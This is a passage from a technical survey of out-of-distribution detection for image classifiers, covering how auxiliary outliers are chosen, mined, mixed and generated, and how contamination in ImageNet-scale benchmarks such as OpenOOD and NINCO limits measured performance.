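Collecting more auxiliary images from the same source reduces only the last term. The distance term stays the same and can be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $L$ is 0.1 and the distance is 24. The bound then allows the average outlier loss to rise by 2.4. With ten classes, a prediction with a top probability of 95 percent has a loss about 2.4 above the minimum, so the bound could not rule out a model that is this confident on every test outlier. Calculating the distance also requires a sample of the test outliers, which are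 unknown in practice.

This is an upper bound, so a large distance does not imply poor detection. Smooth noise is presumably far from OpenImages, yet outlier exposure detected it almost perfectly. CIFAR-10 images may well be closer, but they were much harder to detect.

Wang, Fang and colleagues try to reduce the distance term with distributional-augmented learning (DAL). DAL trains on the distribution with the highest outlier loss within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers. The set of distributions within this distance, called a Wasserstein ball, can include images missing from the auxiliary collection. The distance in the bound then becomes $\max(W - \rho, 0)$, which is zero if the ball contains the test distribution.

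A larger ball also makes the training task harder, so the minimum in the first term can rise. The theorem does not resolve this conflict, which is most serious for near-OOD images. If the ball reaches a test distribution very close to the ID data, it almost reaches the ID data as well. The model must then learn to make confident predictions on ID images and nearly uniform predictions on images that are hard to distinguish from them.

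Searching through all distributions is infeasible, so DAL searches for a change to each auxiliary outlier's features that increases the outlier loss. It starts with a small random change and adjusts it over ten gradient steps, with a penalty on its size. The network then trains on the altered features. This is an approximation, because the features change during training and ten steps may not find the worst case, so the theorem that motivates the algorithm does not guarantee the performance of a trained network.

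With 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers, DAL reduced the average ID-positive FPR95 across five test sets from 4.67 to 2.68 percent for CIFAR-10 and from 43.14 to 29.68 percent for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 rate fell much more on house numbers, from 46.73 to 19.35 percent, than on Places365, from 54.30 to 49.35 percent.

DAL also helped with near-OOD images, lowering FPR95 from 29.40 to 25.45 percent when CIFAR-100 images were the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Both figures are far below the 54.05 percent that Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained with OpenImages, although the training procedures also differed. The auxiliary collection may explain much of this gap, because its images were processed in the same way as CIFAR's. Wang, Fang and colleagues removed auxiliary images whose labels matched ID classes, but some of the rest may have shown the CIFAR-100 classes used in the test.

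## Choosing, filtering and generating auxiliary outliers

DAL alters its auxiliary outliers during training because the original collection may not resemble the outliers a classifier will receive later. Researchers have also tried starting with a better collection, selecting the most useful images from it, and generating new outliers.

### Properties of a useful collection

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier diversity by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The average AUPR was 78.5 percent with ten classes, 85.1 percent with 30 and 85.3 percent with 50, and further classes barely helped. In their main experiments, the average was 59.2 percent for an ordinary classifier and 90.5 percent for one trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, so ten CIFAR-100 classes were enough for more than half of that improvement.

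Diversity may not explain all of this, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 30 classes contain three times as many images as ten. Comparing two collections of the same size gives better evidence for the effect of diversity. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, whereas 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the larger sample in the main experiments.

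Quite different sources can also work almost equally well. A classifier of film reviews had an average AUROC of 89.3 percent with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and 90.1 percent with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books.

The effects of realism and closeness to the ID data are harder to separate. Noisy ID images failed as outliers, and unprocessed text worked less well, probably because a superficial cue was enough to distinguish the outliers from the ID data. But giving difficult outliers extra weight slightly worsened the detection of noise, so a good collection probably needs some distant outliers as well as close ones.

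### Collections for small images

Many early experiments on CIFAR took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose creators had searched the web for the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database. The creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 after other researchers pointed out that it contained offensive images and used slurs as labels. They considered the images too numerous and too small to check reliably by hand.

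One common replacement, 300K Random Images, is a small subset of the withdrawn collection. Another is ImageNet-RC, a version of ImageNet shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

The choice of outlier collection can make a large difference. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported an average ID-positive FPR95 of 49.21 percent for outlier exposure with 80 Million Tiny Images, while *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) reported 19.54 percent with ImageNet-RC. Both used a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, and the same six test sets. Their ordinary classifiers had similar FPR95s, 78.05 and 80.30 percent, but other training details may have differed.

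ImageNet-RC may have an unfair advantage on these test sets. Several of them, such as a resized version of the scene collection LSUN, also consist of large photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so a network trained with ImageNet-RC could detect them by the effects of shrinking alone.

### Mining outliers near the boundary

The network soon learns to identify most images in a random sample from a large collection as outliers, and these images then have little effect on its weights. Outlier mining selects images that are harder to identify.

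Chen and colleagues train a classifier with an extra class for outliers. For each epoch, they draw 400,000 random auxiliary images and compute each image's probability of belonging to the extra class. They sort the images from lowest probability to highest, so the ones the network is most likely to mistake for ID come first. They then skip a chosen share at the start of the list and train on the next 100,000. The table shows the average ID-positive FPR95 in percent, with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

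| Share of the list skipped | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 12.5% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

The most difficult outliers worked best for SVHN, but skipping the most difficult eighth gave better results for both CIFAR datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many images in 80 Million Tiny Images that nearly duplicate CIFAR images. These images belong to the known classes, yet they tend to rank among the most difficult outliers. ImageNet-RC has far fewer near-duplicates, and its most difficult outliers worked best for all three ID datasets.

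The right share to skip is hard to know in advance. Chen and colleagues chose it on a separate validation set, so they skipped 50 percent for CIFAR-100, which did not give the best result in the table.

Their full method, ATOM, also alters half of the outliers in each batch so that they look more familiar to the network. This adversarial training helps mainly against deliberate attacks. When Chen and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 detectors with tiny changes to the test outliers, the FPR95 of outlier exposure rose from 3.66 to 99.94 percent, while ATOM's was 20.55 percent under attack. On unaltered outliers, most of the benefit came from mining. The CIFAR-100 FPR95 rose from 32.30 to 51.50 percent without mining, but only to 36.94 percent without adversarial training.

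Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can reduce the number of ID examples a detector needs, in a simplified setting where ID data follow a Gaussian distribution. In one case with $d$ dimensions, the number falls from about $d^{3/4}$ to about $d^{1/2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 examples instead of 1,000. The proof assumes that some auxiliary outliers closely surround the ID data, which may not be true of photographs.

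Selecting outliers by the network's current predictions is risky because those predictions may be wrong. POEM, the method of Ming and colleagues, accounts for this uncertainty by using Bayesian linear regression on the network's features $\phi(x)$. It fits $w^\top\phi(x)$ to targets of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images, which correspond to outlier probabilities of about 95 and 5 percent. The regression gives a distribution of plausible weights $w$ instead of a single estimate.

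At the start of each epoch, POEM draws one set of weights from this distribution. It computes the boundary score $-|w^\top\phi(x)|$ for a pool of auxiliary images and selects the 50,000 with the highest scores. The network trains on these images for that epoch with the energy loss, and POEM then updates the distribution of weights.

Suppose the estimate for an outlier has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Selecting by the mean alone would usually exclude this image as too easy. A random draw has about a 6 percent chance of landing within 0.5 of the boundary, so training will occasionally include the image.

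The boundary score may also help filter out near-duplicates of ID images. An image that looks clearly ID has a value near −3 and therefore a low boundary score, whereas Chen and colleagues' method would put it at the start of the list.

With ImageNet-RC as the source of outliers, the average ID-positive FPR95 was as follows.

| Selection of outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, energy training | 4.62% | 19.25% |
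| Chen and colleagues' mining, without adversarial training | 4.38% | 19.96% |
| POEM | 2.54% | 15.14% |

POEM's standard deviation on CIFAR-100 was 1.16 points over five runs, so its advantage there is unlikely to be chance. The simpler mining method was no better than random selection on CIFAR-100, in contrast to Chen and colleagues' own results. Ming and colleagues also trained with three times as many random outliers. This increased the training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours, compared with 10.3 hours for POEM, but reduced FPR95 only from 19.25 to 19.19 percent.

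### Mixing and extrapolating

Mining can only find images that are already in the collection. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) proposes MixOE, which creates intermediate images by combining an ID image with an outlier. If $a$ is the share of the ID image, $y$ its class and $K$ the number of classes, the new image and its target probabilities are

$$\tilde{x} = a\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-a)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad t_k = a\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{1-a}{K},$$

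where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $a = 0.7$, the correct class has a target of 0.73 and every other class a target of 0.03. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the aim as near-uniform predictions for mixed images. With these targets, however, that applies only when most of the image comes from the outlier.

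MixOE is intended for fine-grained classification, where the known classes resemble one another and an unfamiliar class may resemble them too. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, it was the only method that consistently improved on MSP for both similar and dissimilar outliers on every dataset. MixOE worked both when it blended whole images and when it pasted part of one image into another. The paper also suggests that mixed images close to the ID data improved classification by acting as extra training examples, since some of the datasets have only tens of images per class.

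Somewhat surprisingly, this helps with similar outliers, even though a bird blended with a truck does not look like an unfamiliar species of bird. The gradual targets may help by keeping the network from being fully confident just outside the ID data.

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) alters the outliers themselves. For some of the outliers in each batch, its method, DivOE, searches for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that increases the outlier loss:

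$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell_{\text{out}}(x_{\text{out}}+\delta).$$

The search takes several gradient steps while keeping the change within the limit $\epsilon$. The network then trains on both the altered and the original images. DivOE can also use several values of $\epsilon$, which produces both mild and strong changes.

The altered images have energy scores closer to those of ID images, but they remain OOD even when the added noise is visible. The noise is unlikely to turn an outlier into an ID image, but it also can't add new subjects, so a collection without birds will still have none.

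### Generating features

Some applications have no suitable collection of outliers. One alternative is to generate artificial outliers from the ID data, often as feature vectors instead of complete images.

VOS, an early method of this kind, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples outliers from its low-density regions (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*). But a point far from one class can still be close to another. If two class centres are four standard deviations apart, a point four standard deviations from the first, in the direction of the second, lies on the second centre.

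NPOS finds ID examples near the edge of the data and adds Gaussian noise to their features, without assuming Gaussian classes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the resulting outliers can be too similar to one another. Their method, HamOS, is designed to cover a wider area between the classes.

HamOS first scales every feature vector to length 1, so that all features lie on a sphere. For each class, it finds the nearest other classes and starts from the midpoint between the two class centres, also scaled to length 1. It then measures how unfamiliar a point $z$ is by its average distance from the two classes $u$ and $v$:

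$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|z-z_{u(k)}\| + \|z-z_{v(k)}\|\big),$$

where $z_{u(k)}$ and $z_{v(k)}$ are the $k$-th nearest training examples from each class.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the point as a particle with potential energy $-\log P(z)$. The particle starts with a random momentum and takes several small steps along the sphere, tending to move towards less familiar regions. HamOS usually accepts the new position, but it rejects positions where the estimated ID density is much higher than at the starting midpoint. It saves the position, gives the particle a new random momentum and repeats the process. The saved positions serve as outliers at different distances from the known classes.

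The network trains on these outliers while learning to classify ID images and form compact, separate classes. Li and Zhang want the outliers to have a low probability of belonging to any class. But the formula in their paper minimises the average log-probability over the classes, which outlier exposure maximises. Either the formula lacks a minus sign or the loss works quite differently from outlier exposure.

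The best control for HamOS is CIDER, which doesn't generate outliers but by default supplies the part of HamOS's loss that forms compact classes. The table shows the average ID-positive FPR95.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 16.28% | 49.64% | 46.31% |
| VOS | 42.37% | 58.55% | 45.96% |
| NPOS | 14.39% | 51.41% | 50.41% |
| HamOS | 10.48% | 46.68% | 44.59% |

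Compared with CIDER, HamOS reduced FPR95 by 36 percent on CIFAR-10, 6 percent on CIFAR-100 and 4 percent on ImageNet-1K. The synthetic outliers therefore seem to help much less when there are many classes or large images. The CIFAR-10 result for VOS is a poor basis for comparison because its standard deviation was 21 points.

HamOS needs only ID data, which is a practical advantage over methods that use real outliers. But its results on CIFAR are well behind the 2.54 and 15.14 percent that POEM achieved with ImageNet-RC. The two experiments used different networks and somewhat different test sets, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

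### Generating images

Other methods generate complete images. Dream-OOD, for example, learns a feature space linked to text and converts points in it into images of outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues found real photographs much more useful than GAN images. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) found the opposite when they trained a GAN to produce pictures that resemble ID images but belong to no known class.

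To find such pictures, they use an ensemble of $T$ classifiers and measure how much its members disagree:

$$\text{MI}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}H\big(p_i(x)\big),$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the prediction of classifier $i$ and $H$ is the entropy. Suppose there are two classifiers and two classes. If each classifier is certain of a different class, the disagreement is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If both give each class a probability of one half, it is zero, even though both are uncertain.

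The GAN's loss rewards both disagreement and visual similarity to the training images. For CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images whose disagreement was between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude those that were too familiar or too strange. Similar images made from ImageNet show fragments of known objects in odd arrangements.

They then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers by outlier exposure with three sets of outliers and tested them on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used as outliers for any of the classifiers. The table shows AUROC.

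| Outliers in training | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 81.84% |
| House numbers | 80.02% | 82.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11% | 82.98% |
| GAN images | 84.40% | 85.63% |

The GAN images worked best for both networks, although they don't show real objects. They were also better than CIFAR-10 for detecting house numbers, where the ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 87.02 percent with the GAN images and 82.97 percent with CIFAR-10. Auxiliary outliers therefore don't need to be realistic if they share enough visual features with the ID data.

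But this is not strong evidence that synthetic outliers are better than real ones, because house numbers and CIFAR-10 each have only ten classes. A fairer test would compare the GAN images with a broad collection such as ImageNet-RC.

Ilyas and colleagues compared generated features with generated images for object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as classify them. They asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to insert them into street photographs, and fine-tuned a detector with an extra class for these objects. They measured average precision, which reflects whether a detector finds and locates objects without too many false detections. On a test set of road obstacles, their detector scored 47.6 percent and VOS scored 1.4 percent.

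Much of this large gap probably comes from the design of the detectors. VOS only scores objects that the detector has already located, while the other model also learns to locate unfamiliar ones. VOS did worse than a detector trained only on known objects, which reached 11.3 percent.

Image generators can also produce the wrong object. When asked to replace a car with another object, Stable Diffusion sometimes drew another car, which would have been wrongly labeled an outlier. Ilyas and colleagues used a second model to check the images and restored the original content when this happened, which left 11 percent fewer outliers than attempts. They found that performance depended more on the quality of the outlier annotations than on the number of outliers or what they showed.

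### ID images among the outliers

Collections from the web have the same problem of false labels, since few people can check millions of pictures for known classes. Suppose a share $c$ of the auxiliary outliers actually comes from the ID distribution. For an ID image with a certain label that never occurs among the genuine outliers, the ideal probability of the correct class under outlier exposure is

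$$f_y = \frac{1+\lambda c/K}{1+\lambda c}.$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 0.96 if 10 percent of the auxiliary images are ID and 0.71 if 95 percent are. An outlier that never occurs in the ID data still gets a probability of 0.10 for every class. A perfect network could therefore separate ID images from outliers even with heavy contamination, although it would be less confident about the ID images.

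Real training suffers more because ID images mislabelled as outliers have a strong effect on the weights. Suppose a classifier with four classes assigns probabilities 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 to an ID image whose correct class is the first. The ordinary loss on this image gives a gradient of only −0.003 on the first logit. If the same image also appears among the outliers, the outlier term with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds a gradient of 0.37, which pushes the logit down about 125 times as strongly as the ordinary loss pushes it up.

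The genuine outlier in the earlier four-class example, with a top probability of 0.90, adds a gradient of 0.33. The mislabelled image has more influence because the outlier loss is largest for confident predictions. In *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) likewise found that the outlier loss was generally larger for CIFAR-10 images than for images from 300K Random Images.

They reduce this influence with the series

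$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n},$$

which they cut off after $t$ terms. Their paper prints $n!$ instead of $n$ in the denominator, but the two versions agree for the first two terms. With two terms, a class with a probability near zero adds at most 1.5 to the sum over classes, whereas $-\log p$ grows without limit. One term would be useless, because its average over the classes is always $(K-1)/K$.

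In the example with four classes and two terms, the unweighted gradient on the first logit is 0.0007 for the mislabelled ID image and 0.019 for the genuine outlier. The outlier now has about 26 times as much influence. Both gradients are much smaller than before, so the loss may need a larger weight.

Fukuda and Aizawa tested the method on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of contamination. When 95 percent of the auxiliary images were ID, the average FPR95 across six test sets was 28.1 percent for ordinary outlier exposure and 11.4 percent for their method. With 90 percent ID images, the averages were 16.8 and 8.7 percent. With 50 percent ID images, ordinary outlier exposure averaged 6.6 percent, and the two methods differed by only 0.4 points on the house-number test set.

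Moderate contamination thus seems to do limited damage on CIFAR-10. A drawback of the shortened series is that it can't distinguish a mislabelled ID image from a genuine outlier that the network confidently mistakes for ID. It gives little weight to both, although outlier exposure should correct the second kind of mistake.

### Unlabelled images from deployment

Contamination of 90 percent or more would be unusual in a web collection, but it is normal for images that a classifier receives in use, most of which show known classes. Katz-Samuels and colleagues developed a method called WOODS to learn from such unlabelled mixtures. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is OOD, the share that a detector accepts is

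$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-\pi)A_{\text{in}} + \pi A_{\text{out}},$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of ID and OOD images it accepts. WOODS trains the detector to accept as little of the mixture as possible while still accepting most of a clean set of ID images and classifying them well.

Suppose 10 percent of the mixture is OOD and the detector accepts 95 percent of ID images. If it accepts half of the OOD images, it accepts 90.5 percent of the mixture. If it accepts a fifth, it accepts 87.5 percent of the mixture. As long as $A_{\text{in}}$ stays the same, a detector that accepts less of the mixture must be accepting fewer OOD images, so the method needs neither labels for the mixture nor the value of $\pi$.

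SAL, a later method, first tries to pick the outliers out of the unlabelled mixture. It computes the gradient that each image would produce in a classifier trained on ID data, and looks for gradients that differ from the ID average in a shared direction. It then trains a detector to separate these likely outliers from the labelled ID images.

Fukuda and Aizawa report better results than WOODS at every level of contamination they compared. However, the outliers in their mixtures came from 300K Random Images rather than the test sets, so their experiment tests resistance to contamination but not the main advantage of deployment data, which is that it contains the outliers a particular system encounters.

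## The ImageNet-scale test sets

Most of the results so far come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small images and at most 100 known classes. Testing a detector on ImageNet-1K requires outlier images that contain none of the 1,000 classes, and these have been hard to collect.

### From ten classes to a thousand

Huang and Li trained on 480-by-480-pixel ImageNet crops, each with 225 times as many colour values as a CIFAR image. Elaborate training methods require a lot of computing power on images this large. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not have enough to train VOS and NPOS on ImageNet-1K.

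Classification is also harder with many similar classes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 classified 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while a ResNet-50 classified 76 percent correctly on ImageNet-1K. When a classifier's confidence on ID images is lower, the threshold must be lower to accept 95 percent of those images, so more outliers pass it.

The number of classes is only part of the explanation. With MSP as the score, far-OOD AUROC was 78 percent for CIFAR-100 but 90 percent for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, although the test outliers also differed. The subset and the full ImageNet-1K share test outliers, so they make a better comparison. Near-OOD AUROC fell from 83 percent with 200 classes to 76 percent with 1,000, even though the 1,000-class network was larger.

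The ranking of methods changes too. A nearest-neighbour score had the best near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 but did worse than MSP on ImageNet-1K. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer, showed the reverse pattern. A good result on CIFAR is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent evaluation is one reason there is no clear winner, and that complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training on ImageNet.

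The 1,000 classes also cover many things people commonly photograph. Almost any large collection of photographs will contain images from these classes, so finding outliers takes much more care than it does for CIFAR-10.

### The MOS suite

Huang and Li built four test sets to evaluate MOS, and other researchers soon adopted them. Three are samples of 10,000 images each. The first contains plant photographs from iNaturalist, a collection covering more than 5,000 species. The second draws on 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg, from the scene collection SUN, and the third draws on 50 categories from Places365. The fourth set is all of Textures, which has 5,640 images of patterns.

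Results vary greatly between these sets. The Mahalanobis score accepted 96.34 percent of the plants as ID but only 52.23 percent of the textures, while MSP accepted 63.69 percent of the plants and 82.73 percent of the textures. An average over the suite therefore depends heavily on which sets it includes. SUN and Places cover similar subjects, so scenes count for half of the average.

### The OpenOOD suite

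Zhang and colleagues kept iNaturalist and Textures in OpenOOD v1.5, left out SUN and Places, and added three other sets. The in-distribution test set contains 45,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Test set | Images | Contents | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 classes from ImageNet-21K | Near |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, mostly species and food | Near |
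| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 110 plant species | Far |
| Textures | 5,640 | 47 kinds of pattern | Far |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied photographs | Far |

SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its creators chose classes from ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection, by their distance from the ImageNet-1K classes in WordNet. OpenImage-O consists of photographs from Open Images that human labellers judged to be OOD.

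To build NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves. They displayed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. They removed an image if an object from any of these classes was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the image didn't show the intended subject. This last rule excluded many photographs of animal tracks and remains.

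NINCO's hardest classes are difficult but possible to recognise. Detectors built on ImageNet-1K classifiers accept nearly all of its Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, but a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, correctly identified 92 percent of them and misclassified only 6 percent as sea lions. The images therefore contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

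Tests on photographs alone can miss simple failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" made of artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey ones. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10 percent of the images as in-distribution. Three feature-based scores that often did well on photographs each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. This matters in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce a plain image.

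ImageNet-O is an older set of 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K. Its creators selected images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, which biases comparisons between detectors. A detector that uses MSP on the same kind of network will do badly by design, while a different detector may look better than it would on a neutral sample. Zhang and colleagues consider its results potentially unreliable for this reason, but *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes it as a valuable benchmark.

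ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, has the same test outliers as the full dataset but requires less compute. The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes can serve as auxiliary outliers, because they are OOD for a classifier trained only on the 200.

### OpenOOD's rules

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had also tuned or even trained their methods on the test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore sets rules for the data as well as supplying it.

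For the ImageNet benchmarks, researchers choose a method's settings using 1,763 validation outliers held out from OpenImage-O. A far-OOD test set comes from the same source, so tuning may favour settings that work well on far-OOD images over those that work well on near-OOD ones.

To keep auxiliary and test classes separate for the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes missing from Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets. They then removed 203 classes related to those in CIFAR, leaving 597 for training. They provide no auxiliary outliers for ImageNet-1K, partly because they found it hard to avoid overlap with the test sets.

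Pretraining can expose a network to the test classes despite the rule against shared classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, for example, may already have seen labelled examples of the SSB-hard classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for a similar effect on NINCO by comparing classes that appear in ImageNet-21K with those that do not. Pretraining did not help noticeably more on the overlapping classes. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for SSB-hard, whose classes all come from ImageNet-21K.

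OpenOOD groups whole ImageNet test sets by measured difficulty. A framework by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv instead sorts individual ImageNet-21K images by the score a particular detector gives them. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OpenOOD, object that this makes detectors hard to compare, because two detectors are tested on different images at the same difficulty level. OpenOOD's groups are cruder but the same for every detector.

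A near-OOD result in OpenOOD is the average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO. The two sets count equally, although SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images. Any problem with SSB-hard therefore affects half of the near-OOD result.

### Known classes among the test outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the popular test sets and found many that showed ImageNet-1K classes. They distinguish two causes. In categorical contamination, the supposedly new class is part of a known one. For example, Places includes hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In incidental contamination, the class is new but the image also shows a known object. A picture labelled "table knife" may include a plate, and a picture of a striped texture may show a zebra.

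The share of contaminated images was 59.5 percent in Places, 41.6 percent in SSB-hard, 25.6 percent in Textures, 20.2 percent in ImageNet-O, 4.9 percent in OpenImage-O and 2.5 percent in the iNaturalist plants. With samples of this size, the larger shares have a margin of error of about five percentage points. In Species, another set based on iNaturalist, the share was 57.0 percent, partly because its many fungi fall under ImageNet's mushroom class. The audit did not include SUN, but SUN may well have similar problems to Places because the two collections cover similar scenes.

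Choosing test classes by name is not enough to prevent this. ImageNet-21K includes both broad and narrow classes, so a class with a different name can still contain or overlap with a known one. Most images in the class "police dog", for instance, show German shepherds, a known class. An automatic filter would not solve the problem either, because it would need to detect known objects as reliably as the detectors the test is meant to evaluate. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and challenging test set requires manual checking.

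### The effect on a perfect detector

Suppose 10 percent of the test outliers are mislabelled ID images that look like ordinary ID images. A perfect detector gives every genuine outlier a higher OOD score than any ID image, and gives the mislabelled images the same distribution of scores as other ID images.

The threshold for the ID-positive FPR95 accepts 95 percent of ID images, so it also accepts 95 percent of the mislabelled images, which make up a tenth of the supposed outliers. The best possible FPR95 is then $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ percent.

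The OOD-positive FPR95 requires the detector to flag 95 percent of the supposed outliers. Only 90 percent are genuine, so it must also flag half of the mislabelled images. Since these look like ordinary ID images, the same threshold flags half of all ID images, so FPR95 cannot fall below 50 percent.

In general, if a share $c$ of the test outliers is really ID, the best possible values are

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID-positive}} = 0.95c, \qquad \text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD-positive}} = \max\left(0,\, 1-\frac{0.05}{c}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1-\frac{c}{2}.$$

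The AUROC formula holds because a mislabelled image scores higher than a random ID image only half the time. The table applies these formulas to the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured.

| Test set | Share really ID | Best ID-positive FPR95 | Best OOD-positive FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 91.6% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 91.2% | 71.5% |
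| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 75.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0% | 98.8% |

Contamination of up to 5 percent does not affect the OOD-positive version of FPR95, because the detector is already allowed to miss 5 percent of the outliers. Above 5 percent, the metric deteriorates rapidly.

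If OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample, a perfect detector would have a near-OOD AUROC of about 90 percent, the average of 79 on SSB-hard and 100 on NINCO. A near-OOD AUROC of 80 percent would then be about 10 points below the practical maximum rather than 20.

A detector can beat these limits because many mislabelled images do not look like ordinary ID images. The known object may be small, partly hidden or in the background, and a detector that misses it can score better than a perfect one. This happened on Species, where a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted 49.5 percent of the images, less than the supposed minimum of 54.2 percent.

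Contamination can therefore penalise a better classifier. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of a flying fox, which is OOD, has oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as a success.

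### Rankings after cleaning

Removing the contaminated and unclear images made detectors look much better. The table shows the ID-positive FPR95 of a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Test set | MSP, original | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2% | 36.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
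| iNaturalist | 15.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

On Places, the gap between the two scores grew from 1.2 to 7.9 points. Contamination had hidden most of the Mahalanobis score's advantage, because both scores accepted many of the images with known objects as in-distribution. The results on OpenImage-O, which was already fairly clean, barely changed.

The order of the methods changed much less than the gaps between them. On Places, energy replaced ViM as the best method for this network, but the cleaned sample had only about 150 images, and energy led by only one image. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's features the ID training data cannot explain.

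Bitterwolf and colleagues found clearer changes when they compared NINCO with the older test sets. For another Vision Transformer, the best method was ViM on the older sets but Mahalanobis on NINCO. Relative Mahalanobis, which corrects for an image's distance from the ID data as a whole, rose from sixth to second. With MSP as the score, networks pretrained with CLIP on image–text pairs did best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO.

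Cleaning can explain only part of these changes, since NINCO also contains different classes. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, ViM and Mahalanobis tied for this Vision Transformer with an average FPR95 of 22.4 percent. On NINCO, Mahalanobis beat ViM by about five points. One of the CLIP networks still beat the ConvNeXt on the cleaned samples, with an FPR95 of 37.3 percent against 38.6 percent, so the ConvNeXt's lead on NINCO seems to come mainly from the choice of classes.

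### The full-spectrum test

In a standard test, all the ID images come from ImageNet's validation set. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test uses the same outliers but adds images of known classes whose appearance has changed, which a detector should still accept.

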